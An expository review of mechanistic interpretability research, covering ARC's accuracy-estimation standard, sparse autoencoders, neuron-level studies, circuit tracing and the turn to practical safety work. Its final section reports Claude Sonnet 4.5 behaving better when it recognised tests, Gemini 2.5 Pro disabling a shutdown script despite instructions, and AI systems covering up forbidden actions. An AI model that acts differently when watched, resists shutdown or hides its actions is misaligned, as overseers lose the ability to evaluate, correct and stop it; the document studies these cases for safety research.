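Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has made such estimates its standard for explanation. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, meant as test cases for attempts to understand networks fully.

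Under ARC's standard, an explanation of a network has to yield an estimate of its accuracy or loss, deduced from the weights. The competitor is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting its mistakes. Sampling N inputs gives an average squared error of

V / N,

where V is the variance of the result from one input to another. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, 10,000 samples typically give an estimate within about 0.2 percentage points. The deductive estimate has to be at least as accurate for the same amount of computation.

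ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates what "deductive" means with a hypothetical network that outputs 0 or 1 for each n-bit input. An initial analysis of the network's structure suggests an average output of 0, but 100 tested inputs all give 1. A sampler would conclude that the average is about 1. A deductive estimator may count only the 100 inputs it has checked, giving an estimate of 100/2ⁿ, until an analysis of the weights supplies a reason to expect 1 on other inputs. To stop explanations from simply stating the answer, ARC's formal version requires estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

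The AlgZoo networks ARC has studied most are recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and give the position of the second-largest. The smallest has two hidden neurons, reads two numbers and has 10 parameters. ARC built a perfect version by hand whose neurons end up holding

ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁),

where x₀ is the first number and x₁ the second. If the inputs are 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, which tells the network that the first number is smaller. The trained network does nearly the same thing, but in some cases it weights the two numbers slightly unequally, by about 1 part in 2,048. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to do as well.

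ARC's further test for full understanding, called surprise accounting, counts in bits how many unexplained coincidences an explanation relies on. Checking whether a weight is positive or negative adds one bit, because it could have been either. For the smallest network, 14 such checks, 4 comparisons and two near-equalities worth about 11 bits each came to around 40 bits. An explanation is complete if this total is no more than the bits of selection that training needed to find the weights. ARC thinks 40 "plausibly" meets this condition, but it did not measure the selection, so the test still involves some judgement.

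The next network has four hidden neurons and 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input, and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every case separately was no longer a satisfactory explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the work. ARC's estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. In January 2026, this was the largest network ARC believed it more or less fully understood.

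ARC did not manage to explain a network with 16 hidden neurons and 432 parameters that takes ten numbers as input, but it did work out what five of the neurons do. One approximately stores the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and another stores how much the latest number raised that maximum. Others track the maximum with one particular number left out, which helps find the second-largest number because it is the maximum once the largest is excluded. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but it needs 22 hidden neurons. Most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have many strong connections, and ARC could not match them to anything in its handmade version. ARC challenged the research community to estimate the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does.

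Readers soon made some progress in the comments. One found a formula that explained about 99% of the variation in four neurons, although only 95% for some subsets of inputs. It used the largest number so far, the second-largest, and the time since the largest appeared. Another described the hidden state as moving along a spiral, with its angle indicating a position in the list, plus a smaller correction that depends on which of the two largest numbers came first. Someone asked whether this could become an estimate of accuracy and was told it was getting close. Such an estimate would require deducing the patterns from the weights, whereas much of the description came from watching the network run.

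ARC's main advance since then is on networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from May 2026, reports estimates of such networks' average output that beat sampling across a wide range of amounts of computation, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the operations. The underlying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), explains that the method passes a probability distribution through the layers instead of individual inputs. For example, if a neuron's weighted sum follows a standard normal distribution, its average activation after the ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, which can be calculated without running the network.

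The method assumes random weights and doesn't track the patterns that training creates. When ARC announced a contest to improve the method, it acknowledged that current methods break down as networks get deeper and that trained networks are challenging "even for tiny models". The 432-parameter network is therefore still much harder to explain than the size of the random networks might suggest.

### Is this a test of understanding?

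The standard exposes a weakness in ordinary explanations. The running-maximum explanation of the 432-parameter network leaves out whatever causes most of the network's mistakes. A network that worked as described should be right 99% of the time, but the actual one is right 95.3% of the time. Someone who read the explanation could easily miss this gap and think they understood the network. Having to produce a number makes such omissions hard to overlook, and nobody has to agree on whether a label such as "stores the maximum" is appropriate.

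An explanation could meet the standard without anyone understanding the network. ARC expects that the explanations it wants may be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people, and that an algorithm, rather than a person, would read them. It describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'". ARC's view is almost the opposite of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which assumes that people can understand what networks learn.

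Beating random sampling does not require a learned mechanism either. ARC's clearest success is with random networks, which other researchers use as controls because they have learned nothing. The estimates depend on general facts about how random weights behave, not on which parts play which roles. A method can also beat random sampling by running a network on carefully spaced inputs, which involves no explanation. One entrant in ARC's contest described a method that passes 66,048 fixed points through each network. ARC's requirement that estimates be deductive is supposed to exclude such methods from its research standard, but ARC admits that it has no formal definition of "deductive".

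Conversely, a good explanation of a network can fail to estimate its loss more efficiently than sampling does. When Nanda and colleagues replaced their network's output scores with the formula from their explanation, the loss fell to about a fifth of its real value, so the formula estimates the loss poorly. Yet the explanation correctly describes how the network adds, and its error comes from leaving out noise that hardly ever affects an answer. Sampling also works unusually well here, because running all 12,769 inputs takes very little time and gives the exact loss.

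The standard makes most sense for rare failures, where people most need an explanation to give them a numerical estimate of the risk. ARC gives the example of a disaster that happens only if three independent one-in-a-million conditions all hold. Measuring the combined risk by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately with about 3 million runs in total.

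Competing with sampling seems too strict in some ways and too lenient in others as a test of whether an explanation recovers a network's functional organisation. A more suitable test for the 432-parameter network would be to give someone the explanation and a set of new lists, then ask them to predict which lists the network will get wrong and how its mistakes will change when researchers disable particular neurons. Guessing that the network is always right would be 95.3% accurate, so the score should depend on how many of the mistakes they identify and how many false alarms they raise.

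## How much has been explained in large language models?

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model that researchers examined closely in 2026, has about 80 million times as many parameters as the network ARC could not fully explain. Nobody has tried to explain everything such a model does. Researchers have proposed ways to divide language models into parts and have traced some individual answers through those parts.

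### Rewriting neurons as features

Rabiza's language case comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study by Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues trained a transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One of its neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers suspected superposition and used a sparse autoencoder to look for more specific features.

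The autoencoder takes the layer's activations x and first computes how active each feature is:

f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c).

It then rebuilds the activations as x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, the same sum of feature directions that Gorton used for the curve detectors. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x).

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Suppose two neurons have activations (3, 4), and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could use the first direction with strength 3 and the second with strength 4, or the third alone with strength 5. Both solutions reconstruct (3, 4) exactly, but the penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the single feature, which is the right choice only if the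 network itself uses few features at a time.

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion sets of activations, and focused on one with 4,096. Some of its features responded to Arabic script or DNA sequences. A rater scored samples of neurons and features on a 14-point scale without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, and features scored far higher.

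They also intervened on features. Removing one made the tokens associated with it less likely, and fixing one at a high value made the model write the corresponding kind of text. This is good evidence because the autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on what the rest of the model does with them. A feature that existed only in the training text would not be expected to have the right effect on the output.

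As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights and trained another autoencoder on its activations. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, and the researchers could not make much sense of the rest. Heap and colleagues later found that features from random and trained transformers can get similar interpretability scores. The two findings may be compatible, because features that respond to only one word, such as "file", are easy to describe and could score well on average without reflecting anything the model had learned.

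The 4,096 features recovered 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's performance. If removing the layer raised the loss by 1 unit, replacing its activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction would raise it by 0.21. Bricken and colleagues warned that the 79% figure could mislead, because the remaining 21% probably needs a disproportionate number of additional features and not all of the 4,096 have a clear interpretation. The figure measures how well the autoencoder copies the layer, which does not depend on whether anyone has interpreted the features.

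Bricken and colleagues described dividing a model into components as "just the beginning" of mechanistic interpretability. They had found candidate components and shown what some of them respond to and which outputs they promote. Finding a feature for base64, a way of writing computer files as text, does not explain how the model recognises base64. Explaining that would require tracing the feature back through the attention layer to the input, much as the OpenAI team traced curve detectors back to edges.

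### Missing and unstable features

The number of features found for a concept depends on the size of the autoencoder. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, and with 4,096 they found three. One of the three responded more to letters and another more to digits. The third puzzled them until they noticed that it responded to base64 that decodes into ordinary text, a discovery nobody would have thought to look for. But larger autoencoders split the base64 features further, and one of them had more than a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts.

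Bricken and colleagues suggested that small autoencoders summarise a finer set of true features, in which case splitting does little harm. Absorption is a more serious fault. An autoencoder might have a general feature for words beginning with S and a specific one for "snake". Since the penalty discourages activating both, the specific feature may also come to represent the first letter, leaving the general feature inactive on "snake". Someone who relied on the general feature would wrongly conclude that the model had not registered the first letter. Lamsiyah and colleagues note in their survey that an inactive feature does not mean the information is absent.

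The survey also describes a synthetic test in which researchers made up 128 features and checked how many an autoencoder could recover. One common type, which allows a fixed number of features to be active at once, recovered 98.4% of the true features when that number was 20 but 23.4% when it was 50. Nobody knows the right number for a real language model, and researchers can't determine it from how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs its input.

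### The return to neurons

These problems gave researchers a reason to look at neurons again. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a breakdown of a model's computation as autoencoder features do, and built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons. Because neurons are part of the model itself, researchers do not have to check whether they are artifacts of a second network.

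Cammarata, whose essay also reinterpreted the cat and car neuron, makes a stronger claim about language models. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The tools, models and standard all changed between the two figures, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much more interpretable neurons became.

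The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be before it is ignored. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. An automatic tool gave it "unrelated jobs" because the tool looked only at preceding words, when the neuron was often predicting the word "boat". Another neuron at first responded to the letters "iy". Later in training it also responded to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as reasonable growth, but a sceptic could count two jobs. Cammarata advises against relying on the exact figure, and included one partly because early readers felt lost without it.

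Shone and Dunlap (2026) give an even clearer example of the problem in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's Fellows Program. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B helps produce the word "John" for both a question about the author of the fourth Gospel and one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The inputs that activate the neuron suggest two unrelated functions, but its effect is the same in both cases.

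Shone and Dunlap argue for judging neurons by their effects. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, so its contribution varies only in size and sign. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that the fixed patterns keep roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these mostly represented concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap use neurons for safety tasks.

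### Removing nine tenths of the activations

The most detailed measurements come from Cammarata and his colleagues at Goodfire. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

Tigges and colleagues first removed the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations for each token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that researchers can concentrate on the cases where a neuron is strongly active, which are also the easiest to describe. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations in the top or bottom 3% of its range.

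We can infer little from this result about how many neurons someone would have to understand, because different tokens need different ones. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, also points out that Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts but left intact a shared expert that processes every token. If the shared expert is included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9%.

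The same study applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Among those without mixture-of-experts layers, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
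| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose twentyfold, and the number matters more for explaining a prediction neuron by neuron.

Mixture-of-experts models may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If the router sends an expert only a few kinds of token, every neuron in that expert will respond to only a few kinds. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has reported this check for the model Goodfire used, where routing depends much less on the token's identity.

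### Predicting a neuron from its description

Tigges and colleagues next grouped each neuron's strong activations into modes, according to which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones it affected. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Some neurons were genuinely polysemantic. Modes come closer to describing a neuron's mechanistic role than labels based on texts alone, because they take account of its connections.

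AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested in several ways. In one test, another model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is fairly easy. Random text is seldom about Colorado, so the description "Colorado" would do well even if the neuron responded to the whole western United States. Passages about Utah would be a harder test, as would passages that mention Colorado but don't activate the neuron.

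A description with 95% accuracy can also produce mostly false positives if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and predictions based on the description are right for 95% of the passages that activate it and 95% of those that don't. Among 1,000 passages, the description would lead us to expect about 51 to activate the neuron, but only about one of them would.

The simulation test is more demanding. A model read the description and estimated the neuron's activation at each token, and Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the damage from ablating the neuron these estimates could repair. In the range where the neuron was strongly active, the score was 73%, calculated as

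(damage the simulation repaired) / (most damage the test could repair).

If ablating the neuron raised the loss by 10 units and the test could repair at most 6 of them, a simulation that repaired 4.4 units would score 73%, although it repaired 44% of the total increase. Dividing by 6 is reasonable because no description could repair more than that, but the 73% is not the share of the neuron's effect on the loss that the description explains.

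The simulation test is valuable because it requires the right activation at the right token and measures success by the effect on the model. But to rebuild a behaviour from descriptions, researchers would have to replace thousands of neurons at once, and errors that look harmless in one neuron could then add up. Tigges and colleagues also used the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is impressive evidence that the descriptions capture what activates the neurons most, but it doesn't test weaker activations.

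### How other researchers responded

Goodfire is a company with a commercial interest in the claim that models are easy to understand. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest is a reason to want independent tests of its results, but not to dismiss them.

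One researcher called Cammarata's essay the most important AI paper of the year. Others were much less impressed, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the work on modular addition, found it interesting but didn't think it changed much overall. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it remained unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

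These replies appeared three weeks before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements. The measurements weaken Potts's objection, at least on whether short descriptions can predict neurons. Hilton's objection is mostly unaffected, because knowing what each neuron does separately doesn't explain how they work together.

### Tracing one answer through Claude

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, tried to show how parts work together in an 18-layer model and in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Their method has five main steps:

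1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers using sparse features. A sparse autoencoder copies a layer's activations, whereas a transcoder learns to produce the layer's output from its input. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones.
2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLP layers to create a replacement model, which has up to 30 million features in the case of Haiku.
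3. Choose a prompt. For that prompt alone, keep the original model's attention patterns and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong.
4. Draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. Discard the parts that matter least, and group similar features by hand.
5. Change some of the features in the original model and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

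One feature's contribution to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight connecting them. A feature's total input is the sum of these contributions. For example, if the only inputs to a feature come from two others with activations of 2 and 4 and connecting weights of 1.5 and −0.5, they contribute 3 and −2, for a total of 1. This calculation is possible only because step 3 keeps the attention patterns fixed.

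The largest replacement model for the 18-layer network chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues made this test harder by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The corrections in step 3 guarantee an exact match, so the match is not evidence that the replacement uses the same mechanism. That evidence has to come from the interventions in step 5.

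One example is how Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph has three main routes from the numbers to the answer. One combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to give "the sum ends in 5". The other two estimate the size of the sum with different precision, and one of them puts it at around 92. Together, the routes favour 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. Haiku does not seem to carry a one from the units to the tens, as children learn to do. If Llama adds in a similar way, that would explain why researchers found no genuine stored carry in it.

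The graph contains intermediate features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues explain why features like these are necessary. A feature adds up its inputs before applying a threshold, so its combined input for 1+4 and 2+3 must equal its combined input for 1+3 and 2+4. If it is active for both of the first two sums, it must also be active for at least one of the other two. A feature therefore cannot detect "the sum is 5" directly from the separate numbers.

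They tested the graph by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal values. Reversing "ends in 6" suppressed the whole last-digit route and left the estimate of size mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the units column. By the same reasoning, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the answer was 91. The results are good evidence that the two kinds of route are separate, but the details of how they combine are less certain. Transcoder features are never negative in normal use, so these interventions also put the model in a state it would not otherwise reach, the problem Grant and colleagues described.

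### What the graphs leave out

The method keeps attention patterns fixed, so it shows what information moves between words but not why. In another example, the 18-layer model was given the "N" and had to complete the acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group". The graph showed how the other three words led to "DAG", but "National" hardly appeared. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected where the attention heads attended. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of features.

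The graphs are also hard to read. The default pruning removes about nine tenths of the features and other nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. A person then has to decide which features belong together, and no automatic method that Ameisen and colleagues tried could replace this step. Anthropic's graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas, a collection of online research notes.

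Each success explains one answer to one prompt. To find connections that hold more generally, Ameisen and colleagues looked at the weights between features across all prompts. Many of the strongest weights connected features that are never active together, so those weights have no effect on the model's behavior. Weighting the connections by how often features are active together made them easier to interpret, but the results then depended heavily on which text was used. The method worked better for addition, where the researchers could examine every two-digit problem.

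Other groups have since taken up the method. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. Replication is particularly valuable because the results depend heavily on how people group and label the features.

### A model trained with few connections

An alternative is to train a model that is easier to analyze. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) trained small language models with an architecture like GPT-2's, but forced the vast majority of the weights to be zero. Each neuron then connects to only a few dozen others instead of thousands.

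They chose a set of simple tasks by hand and cut the model down, for each task, to the smallest circuit that could still do it. One task was to close a piece of quoted text in Python, a programming language in which text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with one, and likewise for double marks. The circuit works as follows:

1. When the model reads the opening mark, it records a single mark in one channel of the residual stream and a double mark in another.
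2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer combine these channels. One detects a quotation mark of either kind, and the other indicates which kind it is.
3. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, ignoring the words in between, and copies the second neuron's signal to the current position.
4. The model predicts a closing mark of the kind indicated by the copied signal.

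The quotation circuit provides the most complete explanation of a behaviour in any language model discussed here. It uses five channels of the residual stream, two neurons, and one attention head, which uses one channel to find the quotation mark and another to copy its type. The circuit still works when researchers remove the rest of the model, and the model fails when they delete the circuit's few connections. In GPT-2's name circuit, by contrast, backup heads took over when researchers disabled the main ones, and the MLP layers did essential work that nobody had explained.

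The explanation also makes predictions beyond the original task. If the model represents an apostrophe the same way as a single quotation mark, then an apostrophe inside text that opened with a double mark might cause the model to close it with the wrong mark. A researcher could also take two prompts that open with different marks, swap the signal that represents the type of mark, and check that the model closes both with the wrong one.

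For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Making the model larger improved this trade-off, but sparse models are much less efficient to train and run than ordinary ones. Large parts of even these small models remain unexplained, and explanations were less complete for harder tasks. For a task that requires remembering a variable's type in a program, OpenAI could describe two attention operations that carry the information from where the variable is defined to where it is used, but not the whole circuit.

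Bricken and colleagues had earlier given up on a similar idea, making models legible by allowing few neurons to be active at once. They explained the failure using an example with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron is on only for A, the model can predict the next word with certainty in A but has three equally likely options otherwise, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, there are always two equally likely options, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron that responds to two situations, even though there is no superposition. This supports Cammarata's view that mixed neurons can have ordinary causes. OpenAI's models have fewer connections and many more neurons, so the pressure to share a neuron may be weaker.

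The quotation circuit strongly supports the existence claim, because the model learned the circuit in training rather than having its weights set by hand. It is less clear how much we can learn from it about ordinary models, because restricting the connections may change which algorithm a model learns, much as constant attention led small networks to learn the Pizza instead of the Clock. The circuit is best treated as a hypothesis about how an ordinary model closes quotations, which researchers can test with interchange interventions. OpenAI also hopes to extract sparse circuits from ordinary models, which would provide more direct evidence.

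### A workspace that many circuits share

Some recent work makes claims about how a large model is organised without tracing a particular circuit. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Anthropic's Claude models with a technique they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It estimates how a small change to the residual stream h at layer ℓ affects the final layer, averaged over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

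J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ.

Gurnee and colleagues use this average to calculate, for each token in the model's vocabulary, a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to produce that token at some point. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at once, and the J-space is the set of activations that can be built from a few of them. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the model counted, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer.

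Their main claim is that the J-space works as a shared workspace. Many circuits can write a concept there once, and many others can read it. If "France" is active in the J-space, Anthropic explains in its own summary, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. The evidence includes three structural findings:

- The J-space has this role only in a band of middle layers. The lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, and in the last layers it mainly shows the next word.
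- It has limited capacity, and most of the model's features lie outside it.
- Its directions connect more widely than other directions do with the weights before and after them.

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space. The model still wrote fluently and made many simple inferences, but had trouble with more complex reasoning. An ablation can cause damage simply because it removes a lot of activation, which seems less likely here because J-space patterns are smaller than the model's other representations and the model could still write fluently without them.

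This is a claim about functional organisation, since it specifies the role of a set of representations and how other parts of the model depend on them. It describes the whole model at a coarse level, a bit like saying that a computer's processors communicate through shared memory. To explain mechanistically how Claude names the capital of France, researchers would still have to identify the circuit that writes "France" and the circuit that turns it into "Paris".

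The boundaries of the J-space also depend partly on the method. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and researchers have to choose how many directions may be active at once, which Gurnee and colleagues admit is somewhat arbitrary. There are more directions than dimensions in the residual stream, so the same activation can be described in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues present the J-lens as an approximate and incomplete picture of the workspace. Their findings about layers and suppression would still hold if the boundaries were drawn somewhat differently, but a claim that one particular concept was outside them might not.

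### What share of a model is that?

These studies report percentages that look comparable but measure different things.

| Study | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Contribution of one MLP layer that 4,096 features reproduce | 79% |
| Cammarata | Neuron poles judged to have one main job | About 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Expert activations that researchers can remove for a 2.9% rise in loss | 92.2% |
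| Tigges and colleagues | Repairable damage from ablating a neuron that its description repairs | 73% |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Selected tokens on which the replacement model agrees with the original | 50% |
| Knowledge Atlas, on Anthropic's graphs | Prompts that give satisfying insight | About 25% |

Some of these figures count parts of a model, others measure performance, and only the last counts behaviours that people could explain. None of them measures the share of a model that anyone understands.

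Counting explained parts gives more credit for labelling them than for working out their mechanisms. Olah's team could say what thousands of InceptionV1's neurons respond to, but rebuilt the circuit for only ten of them. For the same reason, Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% could both be true if the first counts neurons with a recognisable function and the second counts computations that someone has worked out in detail. But there is no agreed unit for counting "inner workings", so Hilton's figure is better read as a judgement that the field has barely started than as a measurement.

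Measures based on loss hide rare behaviours. If a model's average loss is 2, a 2.9% rise is 0.058. If a behaviour matters for only one token in a million, and its complete failure would raise the loss on that token by 10, losing it would raise the average by only 0.00001. A rise of 0.058 could therefore conceal the loss of 5,800 such behaviours. An explanation that recovers nearly all of the loss may still omit the behaviour people most wanted explained, such as how the model responds to a request for help with a weapon.

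Counting explained behaviours avoids both problems, but the result depends on how researchers choose the behaviours. Explaining a quarter of the prompts a team tried means explaining a quarter of the model's behaviour only if the prompts were a fair sample. Researchers could draw 100 next-word predictions at random from ordinary text, fix in advance which interventions an explanation has to predict, and report every failure. If the method succeeded on 25, they could say with 95% confidence that it works on about 17% to 35% of such predictions. Many would be trivial, such as the second half of a common phrase, so it would make sense to report the harder ones separately. This would not count whole abilities, such as adding or translating, but it would at least let researchers compare methods by the share of predictions each explains.

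Anthropic has the tools for such a survey but has turned to other work. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim used to be fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but that over the previous year its priorities had "shifted substantially" towards research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

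## Must a successful demonstration be useful?

Lindsey gives practical reasons for Anthropic's change of priorities. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's text will probably miss more of what it is doing. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. They can succeed without explaining the whole network. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation with no practical use should count as a success.

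### The engineer's standard

Stephen Casper, who set the two puzzles about hidden labelling rules, argued in a series of essays in 2023 that interpretability tools should help engineers find and fix faults in networks, and should compete with other methods. The same year, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* complained that most mechanistic work "isn't even aimed at being useful right now". This standard is attractive because it is easy to tell whether a team has found a planted fault, whereas researchers can argue for years about whether "detects curves" is the right label for a neuron.

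Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved to a similar standard. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues write that they used to aim to reverse-engineer networks completely, but that their own and others' progress had disappointed them. Self-repair made their ablations harder to interpret, and sparse autoencoders left errors that showed no sign of going away. The behaviours they cared about had also become harder to study, since these now involved large models that reason at length and use tools. They propose choosing a "proxy task" for each project, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a safety goal, and trying the simplest methods first.

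Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because Sonnet had become better at recognising tests and behaved well on them. Lindsey's team took a pair of prompts that differed in whether they suggested a test, and used the difference between the resulting activations as a steering vector:

v = h(test-like prompt) − h(ordinary prompt).

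Subtracting a multiple of v from Sonnet's activations during the tests made the model less aware that it was being tested, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. Nobody knew in detail how Sonnet recognised a test. The vector might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused the misaligned behaviour instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team doubts this but thinks it is important to check.

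In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. A circuit diagram of the same behaviour might have been correct, but it would have taken far longer to produce and wasn't needed to solve the problem.

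### What sparse autoencoders failed to add

Disappointment with sparse autoencoders did a lot to change the DeepMind team's mind. The team spent much of 2024 improving them, and judged progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. It now thinks it learned little this way about whether the autoencoders were useful, because nobody knew how much reconstruction error was acceptable.

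Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at DeepMind, then tried the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests that differed from those used in training. They compared classifiers built on autoencoder features with linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the raw activations. They had expected the features to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. The probes did better, and in March 2025 the team reduced its work on autoencoders.

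Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar result in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They chose settings where autoencoders ought to help, such as difficult classification problems and the detection of spurious correlations or poor-quality data. Autoencoders did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods didn't consistently improve the results. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers say they were "initially tricked" by promising results several times, until a stronger baseline eliminated the advantage.

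These failures show that the features weren't useful for the task, but they don't show that the features are wrong. An autoencoder calculates its features from the activations, so it can't add information about harmful intent. It could only make the existing information easier to find. When a probe is trained on labelled examples of harmful requests, the labels already specify what it should detect, which removes most of that advantage. The DeepMind team still finds autoencoders useful when researchers don't know what to look for. For example, researchers used them to discover that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or place.

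### Understanding as its own test

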